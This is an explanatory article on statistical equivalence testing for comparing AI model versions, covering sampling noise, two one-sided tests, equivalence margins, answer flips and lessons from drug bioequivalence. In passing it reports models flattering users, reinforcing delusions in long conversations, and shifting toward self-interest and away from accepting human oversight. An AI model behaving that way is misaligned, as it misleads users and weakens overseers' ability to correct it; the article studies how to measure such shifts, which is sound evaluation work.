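# Equivalence testing and smallest meaningful differences for AI model versions

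## Why large samples cannot show that two versions are the same

Equivalence testing is a set of statistical methods for showing that any difference between two things is too small to matter. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic tablet can replace the original. AI researchers now use it for language models, partly because developers replace those models so often. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each new set of weights is a new version. Many people want some assurance that a new version behaves like the last one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who fear that an update will break their applications, researchers who need to reproduce a result, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it.

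Finding no significant difference between two model versions does not show that they are the same, however many answers are collected. The significance test compares how often each version shows a given behavior when questioned. With few answers, it can miss differences that matter, and with very many, it detects differences too small to matter.

### From answers to a verdict

A trait is a measured behavioural tendency. Some traits are rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a version refuses. Others are mean scores, such as an average rating for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on a scale from one to seven. The evaluator measures both from a sample of answers, and a second sample would give a slightly different figure even if the version hadn't changed. This variation is called sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) traces it to two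 sources. A model may answer the same question differently the next time, and the questions are a sample of those the evaluator could have asked. The choice of questions matters even for a model that always gives the same answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Chance in which questions were chosen gives each count a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

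The standard error measures this noise. It is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the true value. For a rate p estimated from n independent answers, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), and for a mean score, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. A refusal rate of 90% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points with 200 answers and 0.13 points with 50,000. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many answers. When two versions answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so the difference is noisier than either rate alone.

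A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. The null is usually that the true difference is zero. The evaluator divides the observed difference by its standard error to get z, then uses z to find the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null were true. By convention, the evaluator rejects the null and calls the difference significant when p is below 0.05, which happens when z is beyond ±1.96. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

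A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The significance level α, usually 5%, caps how often this happens. A Type II error is failing to reject a null that is false. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error when the true difference has a stated size. Power rises with the sample size and the size of the difference, but the test does not guarantee that it is high. With too little data, the test is still valid and keeps its 5% false alarm rate, but it has hardly any chance of detecting a real difference.

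### Two comparisons that mislead

Suppose one version refuses 90.0% of harmful requests over 50,000 answers, and its successor refuses 89.5% over another 50,000. The standard error of the difference is 0.19 points, so the difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.6 and p about 0.009). Yet the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 points, and for many purposes every value in it is too small to matter. For those purposes, the interval shows that the versions behave alike, and an evaluator who relied on the test would wrongly conclude that they don't.

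Now suppose the evaluator has only 200 answers from each version, and the refusal rate falls from 90% to 84%, so compliance with harmful requests rises from 10% to 16%. The standard error is 3.3 points, z is about 1.8, and p is about 0.07, so the difference is not significant. The interval for the increase in compliance runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points, which includes both no change and a rise to more than double the original rate. If the true gap were six points, a study of this size would reach significance only about 43% of the time.

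Holding the behaviour fixed and varying only the sample makes the problem plainer. Here the true rates are 90.0% and 89.5% throughout:

| Answers per version | Standard error of the difference | z if the observed gap is 0.5 points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.03 points | 0.2 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.61 points | 0.8 | 13% |
| 50,000 | 0.19 points | 2.6 | 74% |
| 500,000 | 0.06 points | 8.2 | over 99.9% |

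Nothing about the models changes from row to row. The last column tracks the evaluator's budget.

Language-model evaluations fall at both ends of this table. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for running evaluations across many machines, reports tests on as many as 100,000 examples and warns that datasets this large can detect differences of no practical importance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make an effect far too small to matter statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's tolerance of 10. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, is at the other end. Wang calculates that two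 models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points on it to reach p < 0.05 if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Accounting for the shared questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Changes in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks how to interpret a rise in the misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers per version, that is four misaligned answers against nine, and z is only 1.4. With 5,000 answers per version, z is 3.1. Kaplan also asks how large a change a study could have missed when it reports "no change", which few studies address.

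Researchers in several fields have mistaken a non-significant result for evidence that there is no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although its investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments worked equally well, even though the confidence interval extended to 20 percentage points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect" and found that almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims of equivalence in papers on compressed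 models, observes that at the sample sizes it examines, a non-significant result is often "just an absence of resolution".

### Why the true difference is almost never zero

Even a very large study could show that two versions are equal only if they were, and versions with different weights almost never are. Chauvin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) typically alter all of a model's weights. The probability of each possible answer depends on those weights, so it shifts a little too, even on prompts unrelated to the update. The overall refusal rate would stay exactly the same only if the small rises on some prompts exactly cancelled the small falls on others. Exact ties do occur at the extremes, for instance when both versions refuse every request in a fixed set, but anywhere else a tie would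 be a coincidence.

So the null of equality is false before anyone collects data, and the test only shows whether the sample is large enough to detect the difference. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, treat this as a familiar fact about statistical models in general, since a test of exact equality ends in rejection as the data grow. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a similar problem that social scientists call the "crud factor", the real but uninteresting correlations that link most variables in large datasets and make a null of zero too easy to reject.

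Chauvin and colleagues can detect changes to a model as slight as one step of fine-tuning. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or fragment of a word) in reply, and record the log probabilities that the model assigns to the leading candidates. They then test whether two sets of these log probabilities come from the same distribution. This is the right test for a customer whose provider promised a frozen model, since any change breaks the promise. It's close to useless for checking whether the model still behaves acceptably, because one step of training on ordinary conversations will rarely alter behaviour that anyone cares about.

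Tests that look at a model's ordinary output can err the other way, by missing a real difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares models with copies of themselves at reduced precision. None of the three methods it tried could reliably distinguish the 8-bit copies of two of the models, Gemma and Mistral, from the originals. An auditor who concluded that the weights were the same would have been wrong, and the result would not have shown how much the behaviour had changed.

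### Three null hypotheses

The way out is to change what the test assumes at the start. This requires an equivalence margin, written Δ: the difference, fixed in advance, at or beyond which two versions no longer count as alike. Liu and Gandy set out three possible nulls, which for a single trait look like this:

| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it supports | Who must bring the evidence | What a very small study tends to yield |
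|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | The versions differ | Whoever says they differ | "No change found" |
| A difference no larger than a tolerance | The versions differ by more than the tolerance | Whoever says they differ too much | "No excessive change found" |
| A difference at least as large as the margin | The versions differ by less than the margin | Whoever says they are alike | "Sameness not shown" |

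Suppose that an evaluator can accept a difference of at most two points, and return to the comparison with 200 answers each. The evaluator cannot reject the null hypothesis of no difference. They also cannot reject the null hypothesis of a tolerable difference, because the observed six points exceed two by only 1.2 standard errors. Someone who treats failure to reject as confirmation would take both results as evidence that the versions are alike, although the new one may have become twice as compliant with harmful requests. The evaluator also cannot reject the null hypothesis of a difference of at least two points, which means that nobody has shown the versions to be alike. With 50,000 answers each, the whole confidence interval lies well inside two points, so the evaluator can reject a difference of two points or more and say that the versions are alike to within that margin, even though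 the difference is statistically significant.

Only a rejection carries a guarantee, because α limits wrongful rejections but not wrongful failures to reject. When the null is equality, α limits the risk of announcing a change that isn't there. An equivalence test takes as its null a difference at least as large as the margin, so α instead limits the risk of declaring two versions alike when they are not. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, stress that this guarantee holds only relative to the chosen margin. Lakens notes that no test can show that the difference is zero, but an equivalence test can rule out differences large enough to matter.

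The choice of null also changes a developer's incentives. Under either of the other two nulls, a developer who hopes for a clean result does best by testing as little as possible. When the developer has to show sameness, too little data leaves the claim unproved. The tolerance null is still useful for detecting change while ignoring trivial drift. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a test for any change at all may be too sensitive. But when such a test detects nothing, that does not show that the change is within the tolerance.

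Keeping the null of no difference and requiring adequate power does not solve the problem, because a more precise study can reverse a finding of equivalence even when the estimate stays the same. Drug researchers used this approach for years. They accepted two formulations as equivalent if the difference was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% against a difference as large as the margin. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed the flaw. With a margin of 20 units in a small trial, an observed difference of 10 passes if its standard error is 6 but fails if its standard error is 2, because the difference is then significant. The comparison with 50,000 answers each would fail for the same reason.

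In 1954 Hodges and Lehmann suggested testing whether two means differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest, as *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recounts. The pressure to use such tests came from medicine. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace public concern to the early 1970s, when there were reports of poisoning with the heart drug digoxin and it became clear that tablets with the same dose of the same drug could deliver different amounts of it to the body. Westlake worked on the statistics of equivalence through that decade, and others recast the problem as a test against a fixed margin. Schuirmann, at the US Food and Drug Administration, made the case for two one-sided tests (TOST), which use one test to reject a difference of −Δ or lower and another to reject a difference of +Δ or higher. The agency's 1992 guidance required the 90% confidence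 interval for the ratio of the two products' average bioavailability to fall between 80% and 125%. Psychologists heard about the method several times but mostly ignored it until the replication crisis of the 2010s, when they needed a way to say that a famous effect had failed to reappear. Lakens supplied a primer, a spreadsheet and a package for the statistical language R. Some of the language-model studies now use that package. One of them, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), applies it to all 28 pairings of eight models to seek positive evidence that they are alike.

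## Deciding what has to stay the same

An equivalence test compares a measured difference with a margin, so the evaluator first has to define "behaves alike" as something measurable. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025 consultation draft), sponsors of drug trials should decide in advance which patients, treatments and outcome they are comparing, and how they will summarise the outcome across patients. For model versions, the corresponding choices are the prompts, the configuration, the trait, and whether to compare averages across prompts or results on individual prompts. The evaluator also has to decide whether any change counts against the new version, or only a change for the worse.

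### Traits and prompts

A single overall score is a poor choice of trait to hold constant, because it can hide a change in one behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan saw clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, but no change in the score across all seven. Because Kaplan had chosen those two after seeing the data, Kaplan then wrote new questions for them. Someone who wants to show equivalence is tempted to do the opposite and pick the traits that happened not to change. Naming the traits before seeing the data removes that temptation.

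The measure also has to be able to detect a difference. The European Medicines Agency asks for a sensitive outcome in equivalence trials, even if it isn't the most clinically relevant one, and advises against reducing a continuous scale to yes or no. If an evaluator rates sycophancy from one to seven but reports only the share of answers rated above four, the average rating could rise from 2.0 to 3.5 while that share barely changes.

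Any refusal rate or sycophancy score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations with ChatGPT on themes that might feed delusions. On the chat website, ChatGPT-4o showed more harmful than helpful behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracies, but more helpful than harmful behaviour in three of the five about mania and psychosis. An evaluator who used mostly conspiracy prompts would therefore rate the same model as more harmful than one who used mostly prompts about mania and psychosis.

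Easy prompts, which both versions handle the same way, can hide a difference between them. If both versions refuse half of the test requests every time, a four-point difference on the remaining half becomes a two-point difference overall. With enough easy prompts, almost any change will fall inside the margin. If the claim is about everyday use, the prompts should resemble everyday use, including the easy ones, but if it is about borderline requests, the evaluator should sample those and say so.

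### Configuration and version names

A finding of equivalence applies only to the configuration in which the evaluator tested the two versions. Kaplan's fine-tuned model, for example, looked unchanged only when it reasoned before answering. If the new version comes with a new system prompt, running both versions under the old prompt isolates the effect of the weights, while running each as its developer ships it shows what users will experience. The versions may be equivalent in one of these comparisons but not the other.

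Kirgis and colleagues found that the interface can change the measured difference between two models. They compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the chat website and through the API, the interface that programmers use. For each of the four combinations, they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns, with another model, Kimi K2, playing a trusting user. Two research assistants scored every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. ChatGPT-4o's harmful score was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the website, while ChatGPT-5's was about 2 on both. The improvement was therefore about twice as large through the API as on the website, so using the same interface for both models did not cancel out its effect.

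They also found that the model behind a product name can change. The API name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever snapshot ChatGPT is currently using, according to OpenAI's documentation. In August 2025, the benchmarking project SpiralBench tested the model behind that name and found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October, a test with the same 14 opening prompts and the same grader, GPT-5, found more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the testing procedure is a less likely explanation.

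The size of the reversal is less certain. In the research assistants' scores for the October conversations, helpful behaviour was only about 2.6 times harmful behaviour, and there were just 14 conversations on each date. An outsider also can't tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the system prompt or a safety filter. But anyone who had used August's results to describe "ChatGPT-5" in October would have been badly wrong. A comparison needs to identify each version by a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, and otherwise by the dates of testing. Running the old version again beside the new one is also safer than relying on its old scores.

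### One direction or both

For some traits, only a change in one direction is a problem. It does no harm if a new version refuses more harmful requests than the old one, so the right claim is non-inferiority, which means that the refusal rate has not fallen by as much as the margin, Δ. The European Medicines Agency describes a similar objective for drug safety, which is to show that a new treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. Non-inferiority requires the confidence interval for the new rate minus the old to lie entirely above −Δ. Equivalence also requires it to lie entirely below +Δ. With a margin of two points, a version whose refusal rate clearly rises from 90% to 96% passes the non-inferiority test but fails the equivalence test.

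A version can refuse more harmful requests simply by refusing more requests of every kind. Refusals of harmless requests therefore need a separate non-inferiority claim, that any rise in their rate is smaller than the margin set for it.

Tone, warmth and expressed opinions call for equivalence testing, because users can object to a change in either direction. Kirgis and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them excessively. In August, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and users complained that it was cold and that their old rapport was gone. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. On the website, sycophancy had fallen by about half between the two models. A one-sided claim that sycophancy had not increased would have been true, but it would not have covered what users disliked. Opinions have even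 less of a natural "worse" direction, since a political shift to the left or the right is a departure from the old version.

### Alike on average, different prompt by prompt

Suppose a version refuses half of its test prompts 40% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, and its successor swaps the two rates. The refusal rate changes by 20 percentage points on every prompt, but the average stays at 50%, so comparing averages would not reveal the change, however large the sample.

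The same thing can happen with right and wrong answers:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Both versions score 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 points, so the versions are equivalent within a three-point margin. But the answers to 120 items, or 12%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An evaluator who cares about those items needs a second measure with its own margin, such as the share of answers that change or the average size of the change per prompt.

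Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, brought this problem to the attention of people who compress language models. They used seven benchmarks to test six ways of storing a model's weights at lower precision. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they called flips. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20% to 40% to the multiple-choice figures.

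Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right are nearly equal in number, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one has to land on the single correct option. Dutta and colleagues found that the two leading options tend to be closer in probability when a model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In one compressed copy of Llama 2 70B, 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones changed. Models with many flips also did worse than the originals in open-ended dialogue, a decline that their accuracy did not reflect.

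### How often a version disagrees with itself

A count of flips means little unless the evaluator knows how many would occur if the model had not changed. For example, a version that always answers 680 of 1,000 items correctly, always gets 80 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 240 will score 80% on average. If the evaluator runs this same version twice on every item, about 120 items will flip, 60 in each direction, which is the pattern in the table.

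The evaluator therefore has to measure how often each version disagrees with itself and how much more often the two versions disagree with each other. If the old version gives a certain answer with probability p and the new one with probability q, single answers from the two differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from the old version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). The rate between versions exceeds the average of these two rates by (p − q)². In the example of the swapped refusal rates, each version disagrees with itself on 48% of prompts and the two disagree with each other on 52%, so a 20-point change on every prompt adds only four points of disagreement. Comparing single answers is an insensitive way to find such changes. Asking each version the same prompt several times gives a direct estimate of p and q.

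Self-disagreement varies between models and tasks. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which versions disagreed with themselves on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Models can also disagree with themselves without deliberate randomness. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink before its decisions change, reruns the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently and counts how many decisions flip. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studies models converted to run on devices, and reports flips alongside a test of whether accuracy stayed within one point. The conversions rely on a sample of calibration data. In one image classifier, drawing a new sample undid 46% of the flips, so those flips depended on which data the converter used.

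### Item-level changes between released versions

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied this reasoning to ordinary version updates. Cacioli tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, and sampled ten answers per question from each model. The analysis used the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in an item's accuracy by the standard error of that change, which Cacioli estimated by splitting each set of ten answers in half and checking how well the halves agreed. A result beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change.

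| Update | Overall accuracy | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse | Subject that lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% | Physics |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | Law |

Small gains in the average thus hid much larger changes in both directions, and a physics tutor built on Llama 3 could have become worse after an upgrade that raised the average score. For the Llama pair, checking one answer per question missed 42% of the items that the index marked as changed, and a quarter of the changes it did find were noise according to the index.

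The exact shares are uncertain. The paper's counts for Llama conflict, with 426 changed items in some places and 591 (30% of the total) in others. The index also uses one standard error for every item in a pair, which is too small for the least certain items. If a version has an even chance on a question, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would count every such difference as reliable. But noise can't explain the bigger shifts. Among the items marked as changed, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

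Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that Qwen's 254 declines were within the range that shuffling produced, which extended to 299. This does not show that the declines were noise. The shuffle seems to have tested only whether more items changed in one direction than the other, because 299 is also the 95th percentile if 560 changed items each have an even chance of going up or down. A second set of answers from Qwen 2.5 would have been a better check on whether the items had changed at all.

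### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

Drug researchers had this argument in the 1990s. The 1992 American rule compared only the average amount of drug that two products delivered to the body. As Schall and Endrenyi recount, the biostatisticians Anderson and Hauck had objected in 1990 that two products could match on average and still differ in individual patients. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* explains their distinction. A doctor can prescribe any approved product to a patient who has never taken the drug, but a patient already taking one product needs a replacement that works the same way in them.

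The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), from the US Food and Drug Administration, turned this into three criteria, all on a logarithmic scale:

- Average bioequivalence requires the difference between the two products' means to be small.
- Population bioequivalence takes the squared difference between the means and adds the difference in total variance, so that the new product's results must not be much more spread out across people than the old one's.
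- Individual bioequivalence adds two other terms to the squared difference: how much the gap between the products varies from person to person, and how much more variable the new product is within one person.

The population and individual criteria generally divide the result by the old product's own variability. The FDA derived them by comparing the expected distance between the new product and the old with the expected distance between two doses of the old, which is the same comparison as checking flips against self-disagreement. With prompts in place of patients, the swapped refusal rates fully satisfy the average and population criteria, because the average and the spread across prompts are unchanged. Only the individual criterion can detect the swap. The FDA calculated that even with equal means, about 10% of people could have an average ratio between the products outside 0.8 to 1.25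 if the person-to-person variation reached a standard deviation of 0.136. Tests that compare whole distributions of responses, covered later, also go beyond averages.

Individual results need to be read as carefully as flips. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence* cites a study of cyclosporine, a transplant drug, in which two products met the average criterion even though 38% of the individual ratios for peak concentration were below 0.80. It also cites data on the epilepsy drug lamotrigine in which no ratio between the generic and the original was off by more than 25%, but 18% of the peak concentration ratios between doses of the same generic were off by more than 25%.

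Schall and Endrenyi report that critics called individual bioequivalence a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem, because nobody had published a case of a product that passed the average test and then failed in patients. The FDA dropped it from a follow-up guidance in 2003. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft revision, said that regulators no longer used it and kept population bioequivalence mainly for certain laboratory tests. The 2026 version has since replaced the 2001 document. Part of the idea survives for some drugs with little room between an effective and a toxic dose, where small errors are dangerous. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* that the United States and China still compare the two products' variability within each person for these drugs.

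Drug regulators dropped the individual test because substitution had a long record of safety, and language models have no such record. Whether to demand sameness prompt by prompt depends on who relies on the old version. Someone choosing a model for a new project is like a patient who has never taken the drug, and averages over suitable prompts may be enough. A company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one version is like a patient already taking it. The company can test its most important prompts individually, with repeated answers. For the rest, it can require equivalence within each category, so that a gain in law doesn't offset a loss in physics.

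## Running the two one-sided tests

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 400 prompts to an old and a new version of a model, and a grader rates the warmth of every answer from 0 to 100. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the old version's score from the new version's. The differences average −1.6 points, so the new version is slightly colder, and their standard deviation is 15 points. The standard error is therefore 15/√400, or 0.75 points. Before collecting the answers, the evaluator chose an equivalence margin of three points in either direction, judging that users would not mind a smaller change.

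### Two null hypotheses and one p-value

The new version could fail to match the old one by being at least three points colder or at least three points warmer. The procedure that Schuirmann championed tests these two possibilities separately. If μ is the true mean difference and Δ the margin, the null hypotheses are:

- the lower null, μ ≤ −Δ
- the upper null, μ ≥ +Δ

The evaluator runs an ordinary one-sided t-test on each. The test statistic is the distance from the edge of the null to the observed difference d, measured in standard errors (SE):

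- t_L = (d + Δ)/SE = (−1.6 + 3)/0.75 = 1.87
- t_U = (d − Δ)/SE = (−1.6 − 3)/0.75 = −6.13

With a sample this large, the evaluator rejects the lower null at the 5% level if t_L is above 1.65, and the upper null if t_U is below −1.65. Both conditions hold, with p-values of about 0.03 for the lower null and far below 0.001 for the upper. Equivalence requires both rejections, so the TOST p-value is the larger of the two, about 0.03. Lakens notes that researchers usually report only that one. The evaluator can therefore declare the versions equivalent within three points. If only a loss of warmth mattered, the lower test alone would be enough to show non-inferiority.

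With the older method that drug researchers used, measuring the same difference more precisely could overturn a finding of equivalence. This never happens with TOST. In Schuirmann's example of one observed difference measured with two standard errors, the older method finds equivalence only with the larger standard error, while TOST finds it only with the smaller.

The standard error has to account for both versions answering the same prompts. Lakens gives the variance of the per-prompt differences as SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₂, where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores and r is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 20 and r is 0.72, the differences have a standard deviation of 15, as in the example. An evaluator who treated the two sets of scores as unrelated would get a standard error of 1.41 points and a TOST p-value of 0.16, and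 could not declare equivalence. Pairing doesn't always change the conclusion, though. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which also uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, reports paired and unpaired tests and reaches the same conclusions with each. For unpaired scores, Welch's t-test is a good default because it allows the two sets to have different spreads. *Response drift across frontier large language models* uses it on 62 scores per model.

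### Why the tests use 5% and the interval 90%

TOST runs two tests but doesn't need the stricter threshold that running several tests usually calls for. If a researcher tests 20 traits and reports whichever ones come out significant, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. TOST requires both tests to reject, so the second test makes a false verdict of equivalence harder to reach.

Suppose the true difference is exactly −3, so the versions are not equivalent. The upper test will nearly always correctly reject its null, because the new version isn't three points warmer. A false verdict of equivalence therefore depends on the lower test, which has a 5% chance of rejecting. Requiring the upper test to reject as well can't increase that chance. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues that the probability that both tests reject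 is at most the probability that one of them does, which is at most α. The paper assumes that limit for both tests, but the proof needs it only for the test whose null is true. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) treats bioequivalence testing as a case of the more general intersection-union test. The null is the union of two possibilities, and the evaluator rejects it only when the result falls in the intersection of the two rejection regions.

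A confidence interval gives the same decision. t_L exceeds 1.65 exactly when d − 1.65 × SE lies above −Δ, and the upper test passes exactly when d + 1.65 × SE lies below +Δ. These two limits are the ends of a 90% interval, which leaves 5% outside on each side. In the example, the interval runs from −2.84 to −0.36 points, inside the margin of ±3. A 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, so it corresponds to two tests at the 2.5% level.

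In its draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks for this stricter version, with a 95% interval and a 2.5% risk of falsely concluding equivalence. The guideline covers trials of clinical efficacy and safety but not bioequivalence studies, where the 90% interval is standard. In the example, the 95% interval runs from −3.07 to −0.13 points and just crosses the margin, so the versions fail the stricter rule. The p-value of 0.03 is likewise below 0.05 but above 0.025. Because the two rules give different results here, an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the data could decide whether the versions pass.

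### Four combinations with a test for any difference

The interval from −2.84 to −0.36 also excludes zero, as does the 95% interval that corresponds to the usual significance test. The versions are therefore significantly different (p is again about 0.03) and equivalent, like the earlier pair with 50,000 answers each. Lakens describes four possible combinations, which look like this with a margin of three points and a standard deviation of 15:

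| Observed difference | Prompts | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 400 | −1.7 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| −1.6 | 400 | −2.8 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −4.0 | 400 | −5.2 to −2.8 | Yes | No |
| −1.6 | 40 | −5.6 to 2.4 | No | No |

The result in the last row is undetermined. The observed difference is well inside the margin, but 40 prompts are too few to rule out either a five-point drop or no change at all.

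Two models can be both significantly different and equivalent, even when nobody intended them to differ. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text among the subnetworks of a language model. Two copies of one design, trained from different random seeds, differed significantly in loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). They are also equivalent at a margin of 0.03, because the whole interval lies within it. The paper finds all ten pairs of its designs equivalent at the same margin.

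### Testing for a difference that matters

The third row of the table is easy to misread. The new version is significantly colder and has failed the equivalence test, so it is tempting to conclude that it has changed by enough to matter. But the interval reaches from −5.2 to −2.8, and the true difference could be less than three points. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, warn against this inference and recommend a procedure that Goeman, Solari and Stijnen (2010), in *Three-sided hypothesis testing*, developed for medical statistics. It keeps both parts of TOST and adds a test for a difference below −Δ and another for a difference above +Δ. There are four possible verdicts:

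- Meaningfully lower, if the whole 95% interval lies below −Δ.
- Equivalent, if the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.
- Meaningfully higher, if the whole 95% interval lies above +Δ.
- Inconclusive, in every other case.

The added tests use the wider interval because, if the true difference is inside the margin, the evaluator could mistakenly call it either meaningfully lower or meaningfully higher. Each of these tests therefore gets half of the 5%. The equivalence test keeps its full 5%, so the added tests don't reduce its power.

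With the example's standard error of 0.75, the evaluator concludes that the versions are equivalent if the observed difference is smaller than about 1.8 points, and that they differ meaningfully if it is larger than about 4.5 points. Any difference in between is inconclusive, including the four-point drop in the table. A five-point drop would count as meaningful because it lies 2.67 standard errors beyond the margin. The one-sided p-value is 0.004, which the evaluator doubles to 0.008 before comparing it with 0.05.

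This changes the interpretation of some published comparisons. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a different kind of router as a control, to show that its equivalence test can fail. The control fails the test, with a difference in loss of 0.033 and a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. But the interval includes values on both sides of the 0.03 margin, so the comparison would be inconclusive under three-sided testing. *Collecting, detecting, and handling non-wear intervals in longitudinal light exposure data*, a study of wearable light sensors, separates meaningful differences from inconclusive ones. Of its 21 comparisons, it classes none as equivalent, nine as differing in a definite direction and 12 as inconclusive. However, it used 90% intervals for all three verdicts, and some of the nine might become inconclusive with the 95% intervals that three-sided testing requires.

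An evaluator can also add the usual test against zero without further correction. Isager and Fitzgerald think this is most useful when the smallest effect of interest may change. That could easily happen with model versions, since a later customer may need a tighter margin.

### Proportions

For a trait such as refusal, each answer counts as 1 or 0, and the per-prompt difference is −1, 0 or +1. If b of n prompts change from 1 to 0 and c change from 0 to 1, the difference in rates is (c − b)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. For the two versions that both scored 80% on 1,000 items, with 60 answers going from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the standard error is 1.1 points. With a margin of three points, the observed difference of zero is 2.7 standard errors from each equivalence bound, and the TOST p-value is 0.003.

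*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies paired TOST to pass/fail grades on 635 rules, with a margin of five points. One setup, built on GPT-5.3-chat, passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, but the best setup with GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass. The paper argues that this contrast shows the first result is genuine and not caused by low power. But low power makes TOST fail, so it would not explain a pass. The contrast does show that the grading can tell some models apart. Each setup answered each rule only once, so the intervals do not cover variation between repeated answers.

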